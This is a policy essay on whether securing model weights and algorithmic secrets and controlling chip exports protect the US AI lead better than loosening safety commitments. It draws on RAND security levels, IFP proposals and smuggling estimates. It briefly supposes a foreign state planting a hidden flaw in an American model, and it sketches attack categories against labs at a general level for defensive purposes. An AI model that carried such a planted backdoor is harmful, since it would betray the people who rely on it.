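# The security-first case on the US AI lead: protecting model weights and controlling chips instead of loosening safety commitments

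## What the security-first position claims and who holds it

The United States leads China, its closest rival, in artificial intelligence (AI), but American policymakers disagree about what threatens that lead. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have legal duties and voluntary commitments to test, limit, delay or disclose their models because of the dangers involved. Critics argue that these safety commitments slow American labs down and let China take the lead. The security-first position holds that the United States would lose its lead if a rival stole a trained model or obtained the chips to build one. On this view, preventing theft and restricting chips would protect the lead better than loosening safety commitments.

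A House science subcommittee heard from both camps on April 8, 2025, at a hearing on DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had surprised Washington that winter. Thierer (2025), of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opened his written statement with the heading "China Has Caught Up". He told members that "traditional containment strategies won't work" and that the US should preserve the freedom to innovate, according to Bloomberg Law's *China's AI Rise Flagged as Risk as US Lacks a Federal Framework* (2025). Fist (2025), testifying for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, called export controls the "main — and perhaps only — obstacle" to Chinese parity in AI. He judged DeepSeek's most impressive work to be about eight months behind the American state of the art.

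Supporters of light regulation and supporters of the security-first position partly agree. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold describes the case for light regulation, which holds that firms already have good reasons to behave responsibly, so the government should let them innovate and use export controls to slow China. People who reason this way already accept export controls, which are half of the security-first programme. They disagree with the security-first camp about whether safety commitments set the US back enough to matter.

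### How a file or a chip carries capability abroad

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, specialised chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the weights until the model performs well. The processing power this takes is called compute. RAND (2024), in a report on protecting weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is far cheaper, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words of text) by RAND's estimate.

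So whoever copies the weights gets the product of that spending without paying for it, and can run the model without its maker's restrictions or monitoring. According to RAND, the thief otherwise needs only enough compute to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure the developer chose before training), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

The owner of an AI chip can use it to train a model or run a stolen one. Export controls are government rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), the US restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China as early as 2019 and sales of AI chips from 2022, then tightened the rules in each of the next three years. These rules apply at the point of sale, so they do not limit what a new owner does with a chip once it has been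 smuggled across the border.

Capability can also travel by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek used the technique openly on its own models, to pass the reasoning ability of its large R1 model to smaller ones. A contributor to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from 2025, warns that Chinese developers could do the same with a stolen American model, and so get round the chip controls. (Distillation does not strictly require theft. Anyone who can put enough questions to a public model can collect its answers, and a perfect lock on the weights would not stop that.)

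Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper warns that theft of such insights could "compress years of AI progress" for an adversary. An insight may be short enough to be explained in a conversation, which makes it much harder to guard than a file of several terabytes.

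### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the security-first argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The American lead rests on compute and on secrets, meaning weights and algorithmic insights.
2. Both can leak to rivals, through theft, smuggling or lawful sale.
3. These leaks cost the US more of its lead than safety rules do.
4. So policy should stop the leaks first, and labs gain little by loosening their safety commitments.

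The first half of line 4 follows, but the second half, that labs gain little from loosening safety commitments, doesn't follow from premise 3 as it stands. Even if leaks are the bigger problem, safety rules could still be a substantial one, and a government could tackle both at once, as the light-touch advocates in Arnold's account propose. The conclusion needs separate evidence that safety commitments hold labs back only slightly in absolute terms.

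Strong security slows a lab down too. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) warn that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm US competitiveness. Critics of safety rules make nearly the same complaint. Safety and security obligations also overlap. The safety policies that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023 match a model's capabilities to a set of safeguards, including security, so a lab that loosened such a policy across the board might weaken its security as well.

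Premise 1 also has critics. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) grants that control of hardware mattered historically but argues that AI has outgrown a policy built around chips, so export controls alone will largely fail. Even stopping leaks would have a limited effect, according to Sytsma's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), because the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. On this account, secrecy delays others from reproducing a capability, and the policy's value depends on the length of the delay.

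### What the four institutes have asserted

Four American institutes supply most of the material for the argument. RAND, a nonprofit that does much of its research for the federal government, has worked out what it would take to protect weights and insights against increasingly skilled attackers. CNAS, a defence and security think tank in Washington, has documented the smuggling of AI chips into China and proposed ways to stop it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, published Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad* in 2020, which RAND still cites for its division of AI's inputs into compute, data and algorithms. CSET researchers later traced the Chinese military's purchases of American-designed chips. IFP has turned such concerns into a policy programme for the government.

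The Institute for Progress (2025) states premise 1 most flatly. Its March 2025 submission to the White House calls access to AI chips the "largest moat" between the United States and China. RAND's version is narrower. RAND researchers call weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation and count insights among the most strategically valuable assets in AI. But RAND's 2024 report is at least as concerned with misuse by any attacker who obtains a dangerous model as with the American lead over China.

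All four have published support for premise 2. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argues that smuggling has probably been large enough to significantly undermine US attempts to restrict China's access to advanced AI. In 2022, CSET researchers identified 97 individual AI chips in the Chinese military's public purchase records, nearly all of them designed by American companies. Probably none of the sales had needed an export licence, because the seven Chinese suppliers were on neither of the Commerce Department's relevant blacklists and most of the purchases were of a chip type that the US did not then control. RAND counts one or perhaps two past leaks of the weights of a model that was then among the best in the world, and nobody could undo them.

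The sources do not make the comparison that premise 3 needs, between the losses from theft or smuggling and the cost of safety commitments. CNAS assesses smuggling against the purpose of the export controls, without reference to safety rules. Its July 2025 paper also discusses a domestic threat to the lead, but that threat is permitting and regulatory limits on the power supply for data centres. IFP warns that theft would make American investment in AI infrastructure "count for much less" but never weighs that loss against the cost of safety testing. Another RAND paper comes closest, suggesting that managing AI risk well may itself become a source of national advantage in a world where damaging AI incidents are more common. If that is right, some safety work should count as a benefit. But the argument depends on a possible future, and it doesn't measure what safety commitments cost labs today.

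Three of the four institutes avoid endorsing the security-first conclusion as a matter of institutional policy. RAND says that it does not advocate for specific policies, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", leaving others to judge whether the strictest protection is worthwhile. CSET likewise says that it provides analysis and does not advocate. In a 2022 study published shortly before Washington imposed its broad controls that October, CSET also warned that a sudden, total embargo on AI chips could have "severe and potentially catastrophic consequences" for the American chip industry. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so its papers represent only their authors' views.

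People who make the full argument therefore combine the institutes' findings with their own judgement about safety rules. Even sympathetic writers usually don't go that far. The Cipher Brief's contributor holds that the American advantage "hinges on" protecting breakthroughs from theft and sabotage, which is an urgent version of premise 2. Arnold wants more regulation. He favours mandatory transparency and safety evaluations for models of intermediate risk, and government-audited data centres and vetted staff for the most dangerous ones. He treats security as an addition to oversight and doesn't argue that safety rules impose little burden.

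### The IFP programme

Of the four, IFP came nearest to a complete security-first agenda in its response to the White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The submission covers data centres and energy, open-source models, research on reliability and security, government testing of models, foreign talent, and export controls. Its account of the lead is broader than premise 1 allows. Fist's testimony three weeks later drew on the submission and likewise attributed a large share of the lead to talent and electricity.

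IFP argues that the market fails to produce enough security because American developers are racing one another, and any firm that spends enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers risks falling behind. It proposes "Special Compute Zones", where the federal government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for very large data centres, of at least five gigawatts, if the companies accepted security requirements in return. IFP also wants the Defense Department to build a pilot data centre that meets the fourth of RAND's five security levels, which no AI training centre had reached at the time. The proposal accepts that security puts companies at a competitive disadvantage, which the government would partly offset.

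IFP accepts that blanket chip bans weaken American firms in the short run and may push supply chains away from US technology in the long run. It proposes conditional controls instead, which would tighten the rules but exempt chips with built-in features that hinder smuggling, such as a way to check their location. Its main example of a rule to tighten is an exemption that let most foreign companies buy up to 1,700 advanced chips each without a licence. A smuggler who set up 60 shell companies could have collected about 100,000 chips that way, as many as the largest data centres then under construction would hold. IFP also asked for controls on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market that runs trained models well, and for more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the understaffed Commerce Department office that enforces the rules.

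Neither document is a defence of existing safety commitments. IFP supports much safety research, including a project on the scale of the Human Genome Project to understand how models work internally, and it wanted the government's AI Safety Institute to focus on national security. But Fist told Congress that testing models before release is "likely insufficient" to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, because developers elsewhere will soon publish models with the same abilities. He preferred that American labs use their head start to find new dangers early and help the government and infrastructure operators patch against them. He objected to relying on the tests because he doubted they would work, not because they might slow labs down. Even so, his testimony limits how far IFP can be cited in favour of keeping safety commitments, since he thought one of the main ones inadequate.

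### Shared staff and shared funders

The four institutes are connected through their staff and reviewers. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, became president of RAND in 2022. Fist and Tao Burga wrote a working paper on chip security for CNAS (2024), and Institute for Progress' *Team* lists both as staff. Josh Wallin, a CNAS researcher, peer-reviewed RAND's report on weights, and Buchanan, who wrote CSET's paper on the three inputs, reviewed RAND's report on governance.

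They share funders too. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, is the only donor that CSET's *Funding Policy* lists in its top band, $10 million or more. It gave IFP $2.2 million in the think tank's founding period (Open Philanthropy, *Institute for Progress — Policy Research*, 2021) and later recommended a further $9.3 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2023). It also gave RAND $2.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, 2025). Good Ventures, the foundation through which much of Open Philanthropy's money flows, gave CNAS $1.9 million for work on AI policy in 2024 (tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*). The Smith Richardson Foundation has funded all four institutes.

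These organizations vary widely in how much they depend on philanthropy. RAND's *How We're Funded* shows revenue of about $470 million in the 2025 fiscal year, with just under a fifth from contributions and foundations and most of the rest from federal agencies. IFP relies on philanthropy and refuses money from corporations and foreign governments. CSET accepts corporate gifts, including a small one from Nvidia, which sells the chips in question.

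The institutes' findings may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four unconnected groups would be. Open Philanthropy also runs a grant programme on the risks of advanced AI, so a sceptic could suspect it of favouring arguments that safety is compatible with keeping the US lead. A better test would be for people outside this circle to check the figures.

Published criticism has focused on a different set of donors. Writers in Responsible Statecraft (2021), a foreign-policy magazine critical of military spending, asked whether CNAS was publishing reports that promoted its donors' interests without disclosing their support. They identified 29 defence companies among its contributors, led by Northrop Grumman, and cited a review of 50 think tanks in which CNAS had received the most money from defence contractors between 2014 and 2019. This criticism has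 little direct bearing on chip controls, since there is no obvious way that Northrop Grumman benefits when Nvidia loses Chinese customers.

Under its stated policy, CNAS keeps sole editorial control, makes every gift conditional on that control in writing, and lists its donors on its website each year. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. CSET requires staff to declare conflicts of interest and, where needed, to recuse themselves or add a disclosure to the report. CNAS's annual list only partly answers the complaint, because someone who reads a single report may still not learn from it which donors have a stake in the subject. Mitch and colleagues, by contrast, name Open Philanthropy as a funder in the opening pages of their report.

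## Protecting model weights and research secrets from theft

The security-first position assumes that a lab can stop a determined state from stealing its models. In a May 2024 RAND report on model weights, Sella Nevo and colleagues set out what different classes of attacker can do and what it would take to stop them. They concluded that nobody could yet stop the strongest attackers.

### Why RAND chose the weights

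RAND focused on weights partly because they are expensive to reproduce but cheap to run once stolen, and partly because they are easier to guard than most of a lab's other secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and many engineers need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources. But the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, and most people who work with the model never need to read the file because they can query the model through software that returns only its answers.

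The size of the model weights helps the defender because a thief has to move them. If the hardware around the weights let out only one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte would take more than eleven days. RAND includes such hardware limits in its fourth security level, but its experts argued heatedly about them. Some thought a lab could impose them with little disruption, while others called them ineffective and said they would severely hamper legitimate use.

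### From attackers to defences

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, security professionals and 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies. From these interviews and the literature they compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. The vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
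- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual routes to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery

Most of these attacks have already worked against real targets. RAND included the rest if most of the experts who commented thought they were likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

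RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) by the resources behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level (SL).

| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Examples | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
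| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

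The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a lab that interests one of them should expect repeated attempts.

With the experts' help, RAND scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score roughly represents the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic, SL1-style protection. A defence against a vector first appears at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector.

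Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. OC3 is the first category to score above 1, so under the rule, defences against bribed employees start at SL3. They include a programme to detect insider threats and much tighter limits on who may work with the weights. A lab at SL2 may have excellent passwords and email filters but still be highly vulnerable to a bribed employee.

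The threshold is cautious, since a score of 2 triggers a defence just as a score of 5 does. A measure's place in the scheme is therefore weak evidence of how likely the attack is. RAND also adjusted the levels over several rounds of consultation rather than applying the rule mechanically, partly because real attackers combine methods and a good defence needs layers that back each other up.

### What the top three levels demand

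At SL3, a lab has to assume that the attacker already has unauthorized access, possibly because the attacker works there. The lab gives fewer people access to the weights and lets everyone else work only through software that makes copying difficult. It needs two independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. It also monitors its entire supply chain, including the air conditioners, and pays an elite outside team to try to break in.

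SL4 requires a lab to protect the most critical points with specialised hardware instead of software and general-purpose hardware, which may mean changing how it sets up its data centres. The number of independent security layers rises to four, because a state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has discovered. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly on the value of confidential computing, which protects the weights even while a machine is using them, but the technology wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. At SL4, the lab also vets its investors and gives its security team the authority to refuse compromises on security.

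SL5 requires eight layers of security. The weights sit on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in production use. A supervisor must be present whenever anyone comes near them. Hardware and software come only from the lab itself or from extremely reliable suppliers. If a critical system breaks down, engineers may not connect an outside device to diagnose it, even if that means a longer outage.

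The authors wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and expected that a lab would need help from the national security agencies to get there. They left out measures that would need novel research, so the obstacles they had in mind were mostly development, time and money. Their definition of success is modest, requiring only that one could "plausibly" claim an SL5 system would stop most top-priority state operations. The exception for production copies also matters, because labs earn their revenue by serving models to customers over the internet.

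### How far the scores can be trusted

RAND describes the feasibility scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. They largely agreed on how feasible attacks by amateurs and criminals are, and on the feasibility of ordinary digital break-ins.

The experts agreed much less about state attackers, who matter most to the security-first position. Some thought that SL3 measures would keep out everyone, which would mean that labs can protect the lead with measures many large companies would recognise. Others said that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, which would mean that even enormous spending on SL5 would fail against the attacker it was meant for. The experts were also split over how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted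 on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND gives reasons to think its scores understate the threat. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Any estimate based on public cases will therefore miss many of these attacks.

The report's scope also limits how far it supports the security-first case. It doesn't cover theft of architectures, training data or source code, or misuse by customers through a model's ordinary interface. It also excludes open-weight models, because there is no point in guarding weights that anyone can download.

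### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

RAND addressed one of these omissions in 2026, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, including Nevo, applied the same method to algorithmic insights. Drawing on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts, they list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new and exist mainly because people can talk about an idea, display it on a screen or remember it after changing jobs.

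How easily an insight leaks depends on its size, how many people need it, where it is recorded and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. An insight's value has little to do with how easy it is to protect. For example, workshop participants said the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the architecture modern language models are built on, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. They also rated several attacks as feasible for amateurs, because these exploit the lab's carelessness and need little technical skill.

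Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, but only that model. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A well-equipped Chinese lab might gain more from a good training method than from a copy of a model that will soon be out of date, while a small criminal group would have little use for the method except to sell it.

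Because a lab can't lock its ideas in one place, RAND's insight security levels rely on compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the second level, labs informally limit sensitive research to the teams that need it. The third level adds formal compartments, with codewords and separate non-disclosure agreements. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, so that even a spy employed by the lab should reach only one area. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

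Much AI research combines ideas from different areas, so this protection directly hinders the work. According to the RAND paper, the first two levels impose little burden and the third a noticeable one, while the top two would probably "fundamentally reshape" how a lab operates. At the fourth level, employees would accept strict rules on foreign travel and social media and would report their relationships. The fifth bans remote work on protected insights and includes on-site living quarters.

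The experts mostly agreed that such measures would be costly, and necessary against the strongest attackers, but they disagreed about whether the insights were worth protecting this way. This complicates the security-first position, because a lab that adopted the full programme would slow the research that produces its lead. RAND doesn't estimate by how much. It does allow for intermediate options, such as protecting weights at the fourth level and insights at only the second.

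### A sprint to SL5

In 2025 the Institute for Progress published Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a plan for closing the gap that RAND had identified. It proposes a two-to-three-year programme, led by the White House, covering hardware, software, personnel, facilities and shared services such as counterintelligence. Every quarter, the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would stage mock attacks on important AI systems, using methods that commercial testers can't copy.

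Construction would begin with a feasibility study and small prototype data centres, which would run finished models but not train large new ones. The prototypes would test the technology and provide a secure place to move a model in an emergency if it proved dangerous after training. Full-scale SL5 facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies.

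Nevo argues that companies won't do this on their own, because they bear only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in an American model for use in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits wouldn't suffer. The companies' published plans at the time support his view. By his account, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event, which would leave those models exposed to insiders and organised crime. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that significantly raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism.

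Nevo's answer to the productivity problem is "optionality". The country would develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to use them, so the programme would not slow AI down. This is a sensible way to gain time, but it postpones the loss of productivity. Someone would have to judge correctly when to start using the tools, and if a state stole a model before then, they would not have protected it. The prototypes would also do little to protect models still in training.

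A year later, the government had only partly adopted this agenda on counterintelligence. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), the White House had told national security agencies to help protect advanced American AI but had not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it had ordered for quantum research.

### Lab security in 2026

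The same article covers a House Intelligence Committee hearing on July 21, 2026, where former officials said American counterintelligence had fallen behind. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said the focus on terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place people inside American firms. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. These are informed opinions about the threat and don't measure how well any lab is protected.

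David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, gave the committee more specific evidence in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. He names three threats to frontier labs: hacking, insiders and large-scale distillation. He argues that no private company can match a state's intelligence services and proposes a "security compact". The government would share classified warnings and help vet staff, and in return the labs would meet serious standards for access, monitoring and suppliers.

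Feith's main case is Leon Ding, a former Google engineer who took over 2,000 pages of the company's confidential material on AI and was secretly setting up a company in China. A jury found him guilty of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets in January 2026. The case shows that a single employee can take a great deal of material, as RAND's experts feared. But Ding took documents, not a model. Feith's opening scenario includes the theft of a frontier model from an American lab, yet he cites no real example, which would have helped his argument considerably. The two leaks that RAND cites involved models from Meta, in 2023, and the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

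Insiders are a proven weak point, but there is little public evidence that a rival state has stolen a frontier model. This is only mildly reassuring, because the most sophisticated operations rarely come to light.

### Do chip controls encourage theft?

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, has argued that chip controls raise the incentive to steal, because a rival that can't easily train its own model has more to gain from taking someone else's. RAND puts the cost of an OC4 operation at up to $10 million, a fraction of what GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train. Any one operation may fail, but a state that has already paid for its hackers and tools can try again for much less. An OC5 operation, at up to $1 billion, could cost more than training either model did, but it might still look worthwhile to a government that couldn't get the chips at all.

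Chip controls also reduce what a thief gains, because a country short of chips can run fewer copies of a stolen model. Stolen research insights are worth even less without the compute to train on. Whether this outweighs the added incentive to steal depends on the thief's aim. A military that wants one capable model for a few tasks needs relatively few chips, while a company that wants to serve millions of customers needs many. Either way, a government that restricts chips without helping labs improve their security pushes its rival towards theft.

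### Does security make racing worse?

Another objection is that secure weights might make the AI race more intense. Suppose winning is worth V to the leader, but with probability p the runner-up steals the winning model, in which case the leader loses L and the runner-up gains G. Coming first is then worth V − p(L + G) more than coming second. Better security lowers p and widens this difference, which gives everyone a stronger reason to hurry and cut corners on safety.

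Supporters of the security-first case argue that a lead gives a lab time for safety work only if rivals can't steal its models. A lab that is eight months ahead can use two of those months for testing and still be ahead. If a rival can copy the model the week it is finished, the lead is gone and the lab has little to gain by waiting. Theft also puts a second developer at the frontier, perhaps one with fewer safeguards, and makes the next round of the race closer.

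I think the reply is right about a leader that would use the extra time for safety, but the security measures don't make a leader use it that way. The reply also applies better to competition between countries than between companies. Keeping Chinese spies out of Anthropic doesn't slow down OpenAI, and Nevo himself describes American labs as competing intensely with one another. A lab under that pressure may use the time gained from a secure lead over China to stay ahead of other American labs.

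## Keeping advanced chips from China

The other half of the security-first programme is controlling chips, because a rival with enough advanced AI chips may not need to steal a model. Since 2022 the US has tried to limit China's access to these chips.

### What the rules restrict

The controls on chips depend on a score called total processing performance. Regulators calculate it by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can carry out each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, scores about 15,800. That is almost ten times the limit of 1,600 for chips that pack their computing power densely, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). Selling such a chip to China requires a licence, which the Commerce Department can refuse or grant with conditions. A president can therefore loosen or tighten the policy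 without asking Congress.

The score leaves out memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a trained model. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, calculates slowly enough to stay under the limits. But it moves data fast, and IFP notes that it runs trained models better than the banned H100 does. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 as well.

Other rules aim to stop China from making equivalent chips itself. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require, and only ASML and Japan's Nikon sell the next-best kind, immersion machines. Khan's (2019) CSET brief, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified this equipment as the main choke point in China's chip supply. Khan expected that without these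 machines and other American and Japanese tools, Chinese factories would end up limited to 90-nanometre chips at best. Leading AI chips were already at 16 nanometres or smaller (a lower number means a more advanced process).

In late 2025, export controls still allowed most Chinese buyers to order an older ASML immersion lithography machine that can make 7-nanometre processors. IFP wants the US and its allies to end those sales.

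AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data. The US restricted sales of this memory to all of China in December 2024. The supply of memory may now limit China's production of AI chips more than the supply of processors does. IFP cites a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, would produce 2.2 million stacks in 2026. That is enough for about 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, the best that China makes.

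For years, Chinese firms that couldn't buy advanced chips could rent them through cloud providers. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* noted that no rule then stopped Chinese firms from training models this way, at home or abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a bill before Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, targets Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

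### What the Chinese military buys

*Silicon Twist*, CSET's 2022 study of Chinese military purchasing, examined 66,000 purchase records from 2020 and found only 24 contracts for AI chips. The military also bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which used American chips. CSET concluded that rules aimed at military buyers would probably fail. It proposed controls based on the chips' technical characteristics instead, and thought they would work only if allies joined in. The performance limits that Washington adopted in October 2022 follow the same logic.

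CSET researchers made a stronger case in April 2026. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, reported on thousands of tenders that the Chinese military had published over three years. Some units asked for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others, many of them trained on American-designed chips. One unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. Other units asked for the chips themselves, including a research laboratory that requested sixteen H100s in May 2025.

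Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the Chinese military would not rely on American chips, for fear of compromising its own security. The tenders show that some units want them anyway, but not how many arrived, and McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they can't assess the scale. Their stronger point is that if the military adopts whatever civilian labs like DeepSeek build, then controls that slow those labs also slow the military, whoever owns the chips. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the private data firm WireScreen, describes a larger collection of more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025, over 540 of which name a specific AI chip.

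### IFP's model of 2026

In 2025 Nvidia lobbied to sell China the B30A, a planned chip with half the performance of its flagship B300 at about half the price. IFP estimated how such sales would affect the American lead in new computing power during 2026, counting all chips in B300-equivalents, the number of B300s with the same processing power.

Selling a weaker chip can still be risky, because labs train models on thousands of chips wired together, and a buyer can make up the difference by purchasing twice as many. IFP estimated that matching a B300 cluster with B30As would require twice the spending on networking, about 10% more on servers and 20% less on energy. Because servers account for most of the cost, the whole cluster would cost only 20 to 25% more.

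The model of the lead is simple arithmetic. IFP expected US firms to make 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Chinese firms to make 167,000. It assumed that American buyers get 75% of the US-designed chips that don't go to China, and that buyers in partner countries get the rest. If a share *s* of American output reaches China and chipmakers can't produce extra to replace it, the US lead is

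0.75 × 6.89 × (1 − *s*) ÷ (0.167 + 6.89 × *s*)

With no leakage, the ratio is 5.17 million to 0.167 million, or 31 to 1. If chipmakers can replace the chips that go to China, the factor (1 − *s*) drops out and the US keeps its full 5.17 million. The quantities reaching China in the table are calculated from IFP's percentages.

| Scenario for 2026 | US-designed chips reaching China (million B300-equivalents) | US lead if supply can expand | US lead if it can't |
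|---|---|---|---|
| Sales banned, no smuggling | 0 | 31 to 1 | 31 to 1 |
| Sales banned, 4% smuggled | 0.28 | 11.7 to 1 | 11.2 to 1 |
| Nvidia sells China 26% of planned output | 1.13 | 4.0 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Nvidia sells China 45% of planned output | 1.95 | 2.4 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| All US firms sell China 45% of planned output | 3.10 | 1.6 to 1 | China leads 1.1 to 1 |

China produces so few chips that almost any leak changes the ratio substantially. Smuggling 4% of American production would take little supply from US buyers but more than double China's. The low-leakage rows therefore depend most on the 167,000 figure for Chinese production, which is shaky. IFP averaged two forecasts for Huawei, of 62,000 and 160,000, and added 50% for other Chinese firms. Its estimate of Chinese memory production would support only 55,000 B300-equivalents, which would put the no-leakage lead above 90 to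 1 unless Huawei had stockpiled foreign memory. If Chinese factories instead produced twice the 167,000, the lead would fall to about 15 to 1.

In the lower rows, the outcome depends mostly on how much China would buy. IFP based its 26% figure on the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls. It based the 45% figure on China's subsidised stockpiling of chipmaking machines in 2024, when several foreign suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue there.

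IFP's headline comparison is between a US lead in new chips of 31 to 1 under a ban and less than 4 to 1 with sales. This overstates the ban's benefit, because the first figure assumes perfect enforcement. A ban as leaky as the one in 2024 would give a lead of about 11 to 1. By this measure, conservative B30A sales would still eliminate most of the US lead, but they would shrink it roughly threefold rather than eightfold.

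All these ratios describe chips added in a single year. IFP put the existing American advantage in AI supercomputing capacity at about fivefold. If the American stock grew 2.3 times in 2026, the rate IFP assumed for Nvidia chips worldwide, that lead would become roughly 9 to 1 by the end of the year with no leakage, 7 to 1 with 4% smuggling, and 4 to 1 with conservative B30A sales. These ratios are much closer together than the ones for added chips alone, but they would spread further apart if the same policy continued for several years.

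The model also counts chips under whoever buys them. Computing power that a Chinese lab rents in Malaysia counts towards America's partners, so the ratios overstate the gap in what labs can use. IFP doesn't convert its ratios into months of lead. It argues that more compute allows bigger training runs, more experiments and more frontier companies. That is plausible, but an 11-to-1 lead in new chips doesn't necessarily produce models eleven times as good.

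### How many chips are smuggled

IFP derived its 4% from the June 2025 CNAS paper on smuggling, which estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers simulated two smuggling routes many times with varying inputs. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, order in bulk and send on part of the delivery. The researchers took inputs such as order sizes from reported cases where possible and otherwise used their own judgement.

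As a cross-check, the study searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but the study describes these data as patchy and probably unreliable. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40%.

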